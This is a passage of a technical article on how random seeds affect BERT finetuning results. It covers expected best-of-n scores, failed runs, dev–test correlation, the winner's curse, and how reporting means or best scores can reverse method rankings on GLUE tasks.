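The assumption doesn't seem to hold on RTE, however. If it did, two restarts would disagree on about as many examples as each gets wrong. Du and Nguyen's ten ordinary BERT-large runs got 29% of examples wrong on average, but pairs of runs disagreed on only 14%. Using the disagreement rate in place of the error rate avoids the assumption. Their test set was half the RTE dev set, about 139 examples, so independent flips would give a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The actual standard deviation was 1.8 points, so there is no sign of real differences between the runs, although a difference of a point could easily go undetected with ten runs on so few examples.

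The recipe of Mosbach and colleagues gave a standard deviation of 2.7 points on all 277 examples in the RTE dev set. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.4 points by Jordan's formula, or 1.6 if their runs disagreed as rarely as Du and Nguyen's. The standard deviation in the runs' actual quality would then be between 1.2 and 2.2 points. So the successful runs may well differ in quality, but the dev set is too small to show clearly which are better.

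Restarts with similar scores on an ordinary dev set can still differ in what they have learned. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models with ten seeds each on MNLI, a large task similar to RTE. Scores were stable on the standard dev sets but varied more on sets built to test particular skills. The gap between the best and worst seed reached 4 points on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on superficial cues, and 10 points on a set about numbers. The examples in such sets resemble one another, so a restart tends to get many of them right or wrong together. Zhou and colleagues found that this correlation contributed much more to the variance in scores than independent changes on individual examples did.

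## How far above the mean is the best restart?

When scores follow a bell curve, the best of five restarts is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Failed runs can widen the gap, because they pull down the mean but hardly affect the best score. These figures apply to the score used to pick the best run, normally the dev score. On new examples, that run is often only slightly better than an average run.

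### The expected best of n

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single restart scores $x$ or less. The best of $n$ restarts scores $x$ or less only when every one of them does. If the restarts are independent, the probability of this is

$$P(\text{best of } n \le x) = F(x)^n.$$

Suppose one restart in ten scores above 73, so $F(73) = 0.9$. The chance that ten restarts all score 73 or less is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The best of ten is therefore above 73 about 65% of the time, and the best of 20 about 88% of the time.

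The derivative of $F(x)^n$ shows how likely each value of the best score is. Weighting every score by this likelihood gives the expected best of n. With $f$ for the derivative of $F$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \int x \, n f(x) F(x)^{n-1} \, dx.$$

Bajgar and colleagues take this standard result and work it out for normal scores, meaning scores that follow a bell curve. Any normal score is the mean $\mu$ plus the standard deviation $\sigma$ times a standard normal number, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The integral then reduces to

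$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n \sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ standard normal numbers. It depends only on $n$.

There is no simple exact formula for $c_n$, but the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values up to $n = 200$. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give an approximation that works from two draws to 100 million:

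$$c_n \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4.$$

The last column below applies $c_n$ to an invented training method with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2.5.

| Restarts | $c_n$ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 74.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 75.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 76.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 78.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 82.2 |

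Going from one restart to ten adds 3.8 points, while going from ten to 100 adds only 2.4. The gains shrink because each additional restart is less likely to beat all the earlier ones. Ignoring ties, each of 20 restarts is equally likely to be the best, so the 20th has a one in 20 chance of beating the first 19, and the 100th likewise has a one in 100 chance of beating the first 99.

The growth is slow but has no natural endpoint, because a normal distribution has no highest value and enough restarts would eventually pass any score. Accuracy can't go above 100, but that limit is 12 standard deviations above the mean, and nobody could run enough restarts to get near it. Bajgar and colleagues therefore argue that a method's "best performance" means nothing unless the number of runs is given. In the BERT experiments of Dodge and colleagues, the expected best dev score was likewise still rising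 at the largest budgets, 625 runs on each of three small tasks and 225 on SST-2.

The formula gives an average, and the best score in any one set of restarts can be higher or lower. Balakrishnan and colleagues also approximate the standard deviation of the best score, which for 20 restarts is about $0.53\sigma$, or 1.3 points in the example. If two groups each ran 20 restarts of this method, their best dev scores would differ by about 1.5 points on average, purely by chance.

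*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 machine-learning datasets, provides a check on the growth rate. It measures AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Reporting the best of 10 seeds inflated AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026. The second figure is 1.6 times the first, matching the ratio of $c_{100}$ to $c_{10}$.

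### Failed runs lower the mean much more than the best

Scores on the small GLUE tasks often have two peaks, so the normal formula doesn't fit them. The rule $F(x)^n$ still applies, because it holds for a distribution of any shape.

When Zhang and colleagues finetuned BERT-large on RTE without bias correction, 48% of the runs ended close to guessing. As a simple model of this, suppose that 48% of restarts score 53, the majority baseline, and all the others score 70. The mean is

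$$0.48 \times 53 + 0.52 \times 70 = 61.8.$$

The best of five restarts is 70 unless all five fail, and the chance of that is $0.48^5$, or about 2.5%. The expected best of five is therefore

$$0.025 \times 53 + 0.975 \times 70 = 69.6.$$

If a change to the optimizer prevented every failure and did nothing else, every restart would score 70. The mean would rise by 8.2 points and the expected best of five by 0.4. Someone who saw only the best of five would hardly notice the change, even though it kept almost half the runs from failing.

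The normal formula gives impossible answers in this case. The standard deviation of the scores is 8.5, so the formula puts the expected best of five at 71.7 and the expected best of 20 at 77.7, but no run can score more than 70. The standard deviation is large because of the runs far below the mean, and no runs are as far above it.

In practice, successful runs vary in score. If their dev scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the expected best of five restarts is 71.2 with failures and 72.9 without. Preventing the failures then adds 1.7 points, compared with 0.4 when all successful runs score the same. The gain is larger because only 2.6 of the five restarts succeed on average, and the best of fewer successful runs tends to be lower. With 20 restarts, preventing the failures adds only about 0.8 points to the best score, but it adds 8.2 points to the mean for any number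 of restarts.

A large standard deviation can therefore be hard to interpret without the individual scores. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 for RTE accuracy over five finetuning seeds, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of five would be about 5 points above the mean. The gap would be smaller if one or two bad runs caused most of the spread.

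Large language models can have occasional bad runs too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) finetuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The low run did much worse on logic questions and left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. It wasn't strictly a failed run, but like one, it lowered the mean (from 76.3 to 73.8) without changing the best score. With the runs' standard deviation of 4.4, the normal formula gives an expected best of three of 77.5, higher than any of the three scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three may turn out this way, but three runs are far too few to estimate the rate.

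### How much of the lead carries over to new examples?

A high dev score can come from a good model or from good luck with the dev examples. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, separate these by splitting each score into two parts:

$$x_{\text{dev}} = q + e_{\text{dev}}, \qquad x_{\text{test}} = q + e_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $q$ is the model's real quality and each $e$ is the luck on one particular set. In their example, one model has a real quality of 80 and loses two points to bad luck on the dev set, while another has a real quality of 76 and gains two points. Both score 78, although the first model is four points better.

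Choosing the highest dev score favours runs with a high $q$ and runs with a high $e_{\text{dev}}$. Only the first kind of advantage carries over to the test set. How much carries over depends on $\rho$, the correlation between dev and test scores across restarts. If a run is $d$ points above the mean on the dev set and the scores are normal, its test score is on average

$$\rho \, \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}}{\sigma_{\text{dev}}} \, d$$

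points above the mean. The best of $n$ restarts has an average lead of $c_n \sigma_{\text{dev}}$ on the dev set. Putting this in place of $d$ gives the result that Bajgar and colleagues derived:

$$\text{expected test gain of the selected run} = \rho \, \sigma_{\text{test}} \, c_n.$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 2.5, $\rho$ is 0.2 and the budget is 20 restarts. On average, the best dev score is 4.7 points above the mean dev score, but the selected run's test score is only 0.9 points above the mean test score, so the other 3.8 points of the dev gain are luck. The table gives the gains for other budgets and for a much higher correlation.

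| Restarts | Gain on dev | Gain on test, $\rho = 0.2$ | Gain on test, $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

With equal standard deviations, the dev score of the selected run overstates its quality by $(1-\rho)\,\sigma c_n$ on average. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for any choice among noisy scores and identifies the effect as the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

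If the dev and test sets are the same size, $\rho$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality between restarts. When all restarts are equally good, this share is zero and the best restart's lead over the mean is due entirely to chance.

All restarts are scored on the same dev examples, so if the examples happen to be easy, every score goes up and the ranking stays the same. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) makes this point about AutoML, software that tries out many models automatically. For one model with an accuracy of 70%, the choice of 277 dev examples causes a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Much of this variation is shared between restarts, and the part that differs by chance is only 1.6 to 2.4 points, according to the previous section's estimates for RTE. Using 2.8 in the formula would therefore exaggerate how much the best restart gains from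 luck.

### Measured correlations between dev and test scores

Bajgar and colleagues measured $\rho$ in a ResNet trained to classify CIFAR-100 images and in the AS Reader, a reading-comprehension model. They trained both from scratch. They trained the AS Reader 370 times with fixed hyperparameters and another 197 times with randomly chosen ones.

| Model | Hyperparameters | Runs | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Dev–test correlation |
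|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | fixed | 74 | 68.4 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| AS Reader | fixed | 370 | 63.2 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| AS Reader | varied | 197 | 61.3 | 2.48 | 0.83 |

With fixed hyperparameters, the dev score was almost useless for finding a better run. A statistical test found no evidence against these scores being normally distributed, so the formula should work reasonably well. The estimated test gain from choosing the best of 20 restarts is 0.1 points for the ResNet and 0.3 for the AS Reader.

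These gains are small compared with the differences that seeds cause. The middle half of the ResNet's test accuracies spanned 0.98 points, while the median gap between neighbouring published results on CIFAR-100 was 0.86 points. The two figures were also close for the AS Reader, as an earlier section showed. Picking the run with the best dev score did little to control whether the seed moved a result up or down.

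The correlation was much higher when the hyperparameters varied, because some settings are better than others and large differences show up on the dev set. Selection then helped on the test set too, where the expected accuracy of the selected run rose from 61.3 with one run to 63.3 with five, but only to 63.5 with 20. The normal formula predicts 63.7 with five and 65.1 with 20. It overestimates because the scores have a long tail of poor settings below the mean and nothing similar above it. A few runs are enough to avoid the poor settings, and more runs add little. Failed restarts have the same effect.

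Reimers and Gurevych found similarly low correlations between dev and test scores on a larger scale. They trained one kind of network 100,000 times on each of seven word-labelling tasks, such as finding names in a text. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.42, and five of the seven were below 0.3.

At such low correlations, the test score of a selected run is nearly as unpredictable as that of any single run. Reimers and Gurevych paired runs of the same method and recorded the test-score difference that 95% of the pairs stayed within. For finding names in English news, this difference was 0.83 points between single runs and 0.67 when each run in the pair was the best of 50. Across the seven tasks, selection reduced the difference by only 3% to 20%. The dev scores of the selected runs were misleadingly similar, with 95% of the pairs on the English task within 0.27 points of each other.

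Jordan tested whether seeds that score well on some test images also score well on others. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, another image collection, and divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. A seed that produced a better network should have done well on both. After the full 64 epochs of training, the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. After short training runs, scores on the two halves agreed much more closely, because some networks had learned more than others by that point.

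The correlation can depend heavily on the model, as BERT's results on MRPC show. As the previous section showed, real quality explained little of the variance in BERT-base's scores but most of it in BERT-large's. The 15% of BERT-base runs with the highest dev scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. This average over 150 runs has a standard error of about 0.07, so the true gain could well be zero. The correlation was clearly higher for BERT-large, and Jordan concludes that running it several times and keeping the best run is worthwhile.

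The dev set may still not have been able to rank BERT-large's good runs, because a few failures are enough to produce a high correlation. In the invented RTE example, suppose that all successful runs have the same real quality of 70 and that their dev and test scores vary only by luck, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The dev–test correlation is then zero among the successful runs but 0.96 across all runs, because failed runs score low on both sets. A high correlation across all restarts may therefore show only that dev scores separate failed runs from successful ones, which is easy. To find out whether dev scores can also identify the best successful run, a researcher needs to recalculate the correlation without the failed runs.

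### Overfitting the dev set through restarts

The same example shows what happens as the restart budget grows.

| Restarts | Expected best dev score | Expected test score of the selected run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 20 | 73.9 | 70.0 |
| 100 | 75.7 | 70.0 |

The first few restarts bring a large, real improvement because they make it very likely that at least one run succeeds. Going from five restarts to 20 raises the dev score by another 2.6 points but the test score by only 0.4. Going from 20 to 100 raises only the dev score. By then the researcher is overfitting the choice of seed to the dev examples, even though no run has trained on them.

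Zhang and colleagues found that as the number of BERT-large restarts grew, the expected dev score kept rising but the expected test score eventually fell. They simulated different numbers of restarts by sampling with replacement from their 50 runs on each small GLUE task. For each sample, they recorded the test score of the run with the best dev score, repeating this 1,000 times. They attributed the fall in test score to overfitting the dev set and recommended a moderate number of restarts, such as five or ten.

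A fall in test score is more surprising than a plateau. In the normal model, more restarts can't lower the expected test score unless $\rho$ is negative, and the score stays flat even when all runs are equally good. Part of the fall may come from having only 50 runs to draw from. The run with the best dev score appears in about 10% of simulated sets of five but 64% of sets of 50, and it is selected whenever it appears. At large budgets the curve therefore depends heavily on the test score of one run. On RTE, Zhang and colleagues had only 139 test examples, so that run could easily have scored a point or two low by chance. Their results are good evidence that extra restarts stop helping, but weaker evidence that they lower the test score.

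The advice to stop at five or ten restarts doesn't depend on the fall. Even if 48% of runs fail, the chance that ten restarts all fail is less than 0.1%. More than ten restarts help only if the successful runs differ in quality and the dev set is large enough to detect the difference.

A larger dev set reduces the problem because luck affects each score less. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found that the inflation from choosing the best seed shrank with the square root of the dataset's size and practically disappeared by 5,000 examples. The four small GLUE tasks each have at most 1,500 dev examples, and RTE has only 277.

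*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect of very small validation sets in a different setting, where a program proposes new instructions for a language model and keeps the version with the best validation score. On Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions, instructions chosen using 16 examples appeared to improve accuracy by 5 points but were actually 1.6 points worse than the original ones, an overstatement of 6.6 points. With 256 examples the overstatement was 2.4 points. This difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.27$), but a statistical model that assumes normally distributed scores predicted similar overstatements, 7.7 and 1.9 points. The model was less accurate on a second task, where it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 examples and the actual figure was 5.5.

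Choosing on the test set would inflate the test score in the same way. *Winning by Peeking* took the models that an AutoML program had tried and compared the highest test score among them with the test score of the model that would have been chosen on the validation set. Averaged over 58 datasets, the gap was 0.11 points with two models to choose from, 0.13 with ten and 0.27 with 80. These gaps are modest, but a researcher could add them to a result without improving the model.

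Many restarts can still bring a real gain when the runs differ in quality. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Classifiers trained from different starting weights varied widely in quality, and training many of them produced some that did better on both the validation and the test data. The test data deliberately differed from the validation data, so luck with particular validation examples is unlikely to explain the improvement.

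## Can the choice of score change which training method wins?

Yes, the choice of score can change which method wins. If two training methods have similar means, the one whose restarts vary more tends to have the higher best score. In several experiments with BERT, one method won on the mean and another on the best of 20 restarts. No choice of score would fix the problems in other comparisons, where either one method had many more restarts or the baseline failed so often that almost any change looked like an improvement.

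### Equal restart budgets

Suppose methods A and B get the same number of restarts and both have normally distributed scores. The expected best of n is the mean plus $c_n$ standard deviations, so B's average lead on the best score is

$$(\mu_B-\mu_A) + c_n(\sigma_B-\sigma_A).$$

The difference in means is the same for any number of restarts, but $c_n$ grows with $n$, so the difference in spread matters more and more. If B has a lower mean but a larger standard deviation, it overtakes A once

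$$c_n > \frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma_B-\sigma_A}.$$

Say A has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 69 and a standard deviation of 3. The threshold is 0.5 and $c_2$ is 0.56, so B is already slightly ahead with two restarts.

| Restarts of each | Expected best, A | Expected best, B | Chance that B's best is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 38% |
| 2 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 51% |
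| 5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 73% |
| 20 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 96% |
| 100 | 72.5 | 76.5 | over 99% |

With 20 restarts of each method, A has the higher mean about 92% of the time, and B has the higher best score about 96% of the time. Two researchers who ran this experiment would usually recommend different methods if one reported the mean and the other reported the best score.

Whether B still leads on new examples depends on why its scores vary more. Suppose luck with the dev examples gives both methods' scores a standard deviation of 1. A's restarts are then all equally good, while B's differ in quality. If a researcher picks the best of 20 on the dev set, B's chosen run will average about 74 on a test set of the same size, and A's will average 70. But the same dev scores could also occur if B's spread were pure luck, with restarts that are equally good overall and get different examples right. B's chosen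 run would then average only 69 on the test set, and A would be the better method for any number of restarts.

Failed runs can also reverse a ranking, although the formula above doesn't apply to them. Suppose half of one method's restarts fail with a score of 53 and the other half score 71, while every restart of another method scores 70. The first method's mean is 62, eight points below the second's, but its expected best of five is 70.4. It wins on the best score because five restarts almost always include a successful one, which scores one point higher than the second method's runs.

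### Three recipes for finetuning BERT

Mosbach and colleagues compared three recipes for finetuning BERT-large. The first was the default, with three epochs and no bias correction. The second used mixout, a regularizer related to dropout that Lee, Cho and Kang introduced in *Mixout* (2019) to make finetuning more stable. Mixout temporarily resets the weights leading out of randomly chosen units to their pretrained values. The third was Mosbach's own recipe, with bias correction and 20 epochs. The table shows dev scores.

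| Recipe | RTE mean | RTE best | MRPC mean | MRPC best | CoLA mean | CoLA best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50.9 | 67.5 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 | 74.4 | 87.8 | 91.8 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| 20 epochs, bias correction | 67.3 | 71.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 62.1 | 65.3 |

On RTE, the 20-epoch recipe beats mixout by 2.0 points on the mean but loses by 3.3 on the best score. On CoLA, mixout beats the default by 6.3 points on the mean but loses by 0.6 on the best score. The two scores also rank mixout and the 20-epoch recipe differently on MRPC, but the best scores there are effectively tied, since they differ by 0.1, less than a single example would change the score.

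The 20-epoch recipe beats the default on CoLA by 16.5 points on the mean but only 0.7 on the best score. Failed runs can explain almost all of this discrepancy. If six of the 25 default runs scored 0 and the other 19 averaged 60, the mean would be 45.6, as reported, and the standard deviation would be about 26, close to the reported 25.6. In that case, 14.4 of the 16.5 points come from preventing failures and only about 2 from better successful runs. Comparing only the best scores would then miss the improvement in reliability, and comparing only the means could make successful runs seem to have improved much more than they did.

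The default recipe did even worse on RTE. Its mean of 50.9 is below the majority baseline of about 53, which is possible because a run that always predicts the less frequent label scores only 47. Most of the 25 runs evidently failed, but the best score of 67.5 doesn't show that.

Much of mixout's lead over the 20-epoch recipe in best RTE score probably comes from differences between the two sets of experiments. The table's caption lists 25 seeds, but all six mixout scores match those in the original mixout paper, which used 20 restarts and batches of 32 examples instead of 16, so Mosbach and colleagues apparently copied them. The default recipe also did better on RTE in the original experiments, with a mean of 56.5 and a best score of 73.6, so mixout added only 0.8 points to the best score there, or about two dev examples. The default's 73.6 is also higher than the 20-epoch recipe's best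 score of 71.1, even though its mean is 10.8 points lower.

### Means and best scores in the mixout paper

Lee and colleagues published both the mean and the best dev score over 20 restarts for 11 settings on each of the four small GLUE tasks. Besides the default and mixout, they tested an older regularizer, weight decay towards the pretrained weights. It adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$$

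to the loss, so the penalty grows as the weights $w$ move away from their pretrained values $w_{\text{pre}}$. They tried four strengths $\lambda$ of this penalty, three mixout probabilities and three combinations of the two regularizers. The table below shows the highest score for each regularizer on its own.

| Task | Mean, default | Mean, weight decay | Mean, mixout | Best, default | Best, weight decay | Best, mixout |
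|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 56.5 | 57.0 | 64.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| MRPC | 83.4 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 38.8 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.6 | 63.8 |
| STS-B | 82.4 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.3 |

Mixout has the highest mean score on three tasks and ties with weight decay on STS-B, but weight decay has the highest best-of-restarts score on every task except RTE. Lee and colleagues point out this difference. Researchers who reported only the best scores, as was common at the time, could have concluded that weight decay, the older regularizer, was better.

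The 11 settings make 55 pairs on each task. Ignoring ties, the setting with the higher mean had the lower best score in 9 of 52 pairs on RTE and in 75 of 146 pairs on the other three tasks together. That is about half the pairs on those three tasks, so the means did not help predict which setting had the higher best score. Many of the settings are nearly the same, though, and the best of 20 restarts varies by chance, so if the experiment were repeated, the two scores would probably disagree on different pairs.

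Some of the reversals are large. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used mixout on BERT's pretrained layers and either left the new output layer unregularized or added strong dropout to it. On CoLA, the dropout lowered the mean score from 57.4 to 48.9 but raised the best score from 62.1 to 64.3. On MRPC, it lowered the mean by 1.2 points and raised the best score by 1.4. Each version had 20 restarts, so the reversals can't be due to unequal numbers of restarts.

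For CoLA, Lee and colleagues also report how many runs failed in three of the settings. A failed run scores about 0 on CoLA, so the average of the successful runs can be calculated from the mean and the number of failures.

| CoLA setting | Failed runs of 20 | Mean of all runs | Mean of successful runs | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7 | 38.8 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| Weight decay (0.01) | 6 | 41.9 | 59.9 | 65.6 |
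| Mixout (0.7) | 1 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 62.1 |

Mixout raised the overall mean by 18.6 points but improved the successful runs by only 0.7. Its main benefit was that 19 of 20 runs succeeded instead of 13. That would matter to someone who could do only one run, but much less to someone who could do several and discard the failures.

The two scores gave much closer results on SST-2, a larger task where failures are rare. Lee and colleagues ran 20 restarts with the default and with mixout plus weight decay. The mean rose only from 93.4 to 93.5, and the best from 94.0 to 94.3.

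### Fewer failures with a lower best score

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern with STILTs. On CoLA, training on MNLI first lowered the best score of 20 restarts from 62.1 to 59.8, but the scores varied less and fewer runs failed. Their table lists only best scores, so the improved reliability appears only in the text and in a plot of the individual runs.

On SST-2 with 5,000 training examples, extra training on MNLI lowered BERT's best score from 93.5 to 92.4 but reduced the number of failed runs from five to one. The paper doesn't report the means, but if failed runs score 51 and successful runs average 92 without MNLI and 91 with it, the mean would rise from about 82 to 89. The extra training therefore did slight harm as judged by the best score, but it would have raised the expected score for someone who could run BERT only once.

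The paper also shows how much a best score can change when only the seeds change. Phang and colleagues report results from the full training sets in one table and from at most 5,000 training examples per task in another. RTE and MRPC have fewer than 5,000 examples, so the two tables appear to repeat the same experiment for these tasks.

| Training | RTE, first table | RTE, second table | MRPC accuracy, first table | MRPC accuracy, second table |
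|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.0 | 74.0 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| BERT after QQP | 74.7 | 76.5 | 88.7 | 88.0 |
| BERT after SNLI | 80.1 | 80.5 | 88.5 | 88.2 |
| BERT after MNLI | 83.4 | 83.4 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

Every score in both tables is the best of 20 restarts, but plain BERT's RTE score differs by 4 points between them. On MRPC, training first on QQP (pairs of questions from the website Quora) or SNLI (a task like RTE) seems to hurt in one table and help in the other. So a ranking can reverse even when the type of score, the methods and the number of restarts stay the same. Training first on MNLI gives a large gain on RTE in both tables.

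### Unequal restart budgets

If method A gets $n$ restarts and method B gets $m$, B's average lead on the best score is

$$(\mu_B-\mu_A) + c_m\sigma_B-c_n\sigma_A.$$

The last two terms don't cancel even when the methods are identical. For a method with a standard deviation of 2.5, going from 20 restarts to 625 raises the expected best score by about 3.1 points, which would look like the effect of a better training method on the dev set.

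Dodge and colleagues changed only BERT's seeds and deliberately compared their best scores with published ones. An earlier section showed some of those scores, and the table below has more, with the kind of score in the last column.

| Model | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 | Score on the small tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, published 2018 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 92.5 | best of 20 |
| BERT, published 2019 | 70.4 | 60.6 | 93.2 | median of at least 20 |
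| BERT, Dodge's runs | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 | best of 625 |
| BERT with STILTs | 83.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 | best of 100 (five versions, 20 restarts each) |
| XLNet | 83.8 | 63.6 | 95.6 | earlier published scores |
| RoBERTa | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 | median of 5 |
| ALBERT | 89.2 | 71.4 | 96.9 | median of 5 |

The RTE score rose 7.3 points, from 70.0 to 77.3, which is more than the 3.1 points expected from the extra restarts. But Phang and colleagues got 74.0 in their other table, and the increase from that score is 3.3 points, close to the estimate. Phang used batches of 24 examples and Dodge used batches of 16, so the extra restarts may not explain the whole difference.

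On CoLA, Dodge's best BERT run out of 625 scored 4 points higher than XLNet and almost matched RoBERTa. But XLNet's developers later published a median of 69.0 over 10 runs, which is higher than BERT's best. RoBERTa's 68.0 is also a median, so about half of its runs scored at least that high. If RoBERTa's successful runs had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as BERT's did with Mosbach's recipe, its best of 625 would be around 73 or 74. RoBERTa would therefore probably regain a clear lead if both models had the same number of restarts.

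On MRPC, Dodge's best BERT run scored higher than XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa and ALBERT, but the scores used different metrics and came from different numbers of restarts.

Dodge and colleagues evaluated each model on the dev set at least 30 times during training, so they may have chosen the best score from many more evaluations than there were restarts. They don't state whether they chose from all of these evaluations, but if they did, the best score on each small task was the highest of at least 18,750.

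Unequal budgets also affected the STILTs results. For the GLUE test set, Phang and colleagues picked whichever version had done best on the dev set, and on CoLA that was plain BERT with no extra training. Their STILTs entry scored 62.1 on the CoLA test set, 1.6 points above the published BERT result of 60.5, even though it apparently didn't use STILTs for that task. The gain probably came from more restarts, small differences in settings, or luck. It contributed almost 0.2 points to the STILTs entry's 1.4-point gain in the average over all nine tasks.

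The same paper compares models with different numbers of restarts. Phang and colleagues ran BERT-large 20 times on the small tasks, but describe no restarts for GPT, an early language model from OpenAI. In the table with at most 5,000 training examples, GPT trained first on QQP scores 0.0 on CoLA, compared with 50.8 for plain GPT, which looks like a failed run. This drop accounts for 5.6 of the 6.4 points by which QQP training lowered GPT's average over the nine tasks. If they had run GPT 20 times and reported the best score, the failure would probably have gone unnoticed.

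Phang and colleagues found that STILTs helped BERT less than GPT, and suggested that BERT's pretraining had prepared it better for classification. The choice of score could also explain the difference. If STILTs prevents failed runs, it could improve the results of single GPT runs but barely change the best of 20 BERT runs. Comparing means over the same number of restarts for both models would help separate the two explanations.

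Two methods can use different amounts of computing even with the same number of restarts. One run with Mosbach's 20-epoch recipe takes about as much training as seven default runs of three epochs. On RTE, the longer recipe is clearly the better use of that time, because its average run scored 67.3, nearly matching the 67.5 from the best of all 25 default runs. The comparison is closer on CoLA, where an average 20-epoch run scored 62.1. If the default's successful runs average 60 with a standard deviation of about 2.5, which fits its best score of 64.6, the best of seven would score around 63, but some of that apparent lead would be luck with the dev examples and wouldn't carry over to new ones.

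A researcher can also try more seeds with the same amount of computing by stopping poor runs early. On MRPC, with enough computing for 20 full runs, Dodge and colleagues got the best results by starting 41 runs, stopping 30 of them after 30% of training, and finishing the other 11. This let them pick the best run from 41 seeds instead of 20. A comparison that matches methods only by training time could miss this advantage.

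### When the baseline is weak

A mean over many restarts can also exaggerate how good a new method is. If the baseline often fails for an easily fixed reason, any method that prevents those failures will have a much higher mean. The comparison is accurate for that baseline, but most of the gain may disappear once someone fixes the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by restoring bias correction to the optimizer and re-evaluating several methods for stabilizing BERT. They used 20 seeds for each method, tried a similar number of settings for each method that needed tuning, and chose the settings by mean dev score. They then compared mean test scores.

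The table below compares their gains over ordinary finetuning with those of Lee and colleagues, who used the optimizer without bias correction. Each gain for Lee and colleagues uses the highest score among the settings tested.

| Method and task | Gain in mean, old optimizer | Gain in best, old optimizer | Gain in mean, corrected optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, RTE | +0.5 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
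| Weight decay, MRPC | +2.8 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Weight decay, CoLA | +9.3 | +2.3 | +0.4 |
| Weight decay, STS-B | +7.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Mixout, MRPC | +5.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Mixout, STS-B | +7.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

With the corrected optimizer, gains of up to 9 points in the mean shrink to less than half a point. Both columns of means use 20 restarts per setting, so the choice of score can't explain the change. The evaluation examples differ, but that is unlikely to matter much for gains this large. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the regularizers had probably been making up for the missing bias correction.

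In most of these cases, the gain in the best score was closer to the gain that remained after the optimizer was corrected than the gain in the mean score was. Failed runs barely affect the best score, so comparing best scores is closer to comparing only the successful runs. But the best score wasn't reliable either. With weight decay, it rose 2.3 points on CoLA, while the gain with the corrected optimizer was 0.4. Part of that difference may come from the number of runs, because the weight-decay score is the best of 80 runs over four settings and the default score is the best of 20.

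The mixout runs used three epochs and no bias correction, so they differed from Mosbach's 20-epoch recipe in much more than the regularizer. To find out whether mixout itself helps, a researcher would need to run the 20-epoch recipe with and without it.

Training on MNLI first was the exception in Zhang's experiments. With the corrected optimizer, it raised the mean RTE score from 69.5 to 81.8. The gains on the other tasks were much smaller, at 1.0 points on MRPC, 0.2 on STS-B and 0.9 on CoLA.

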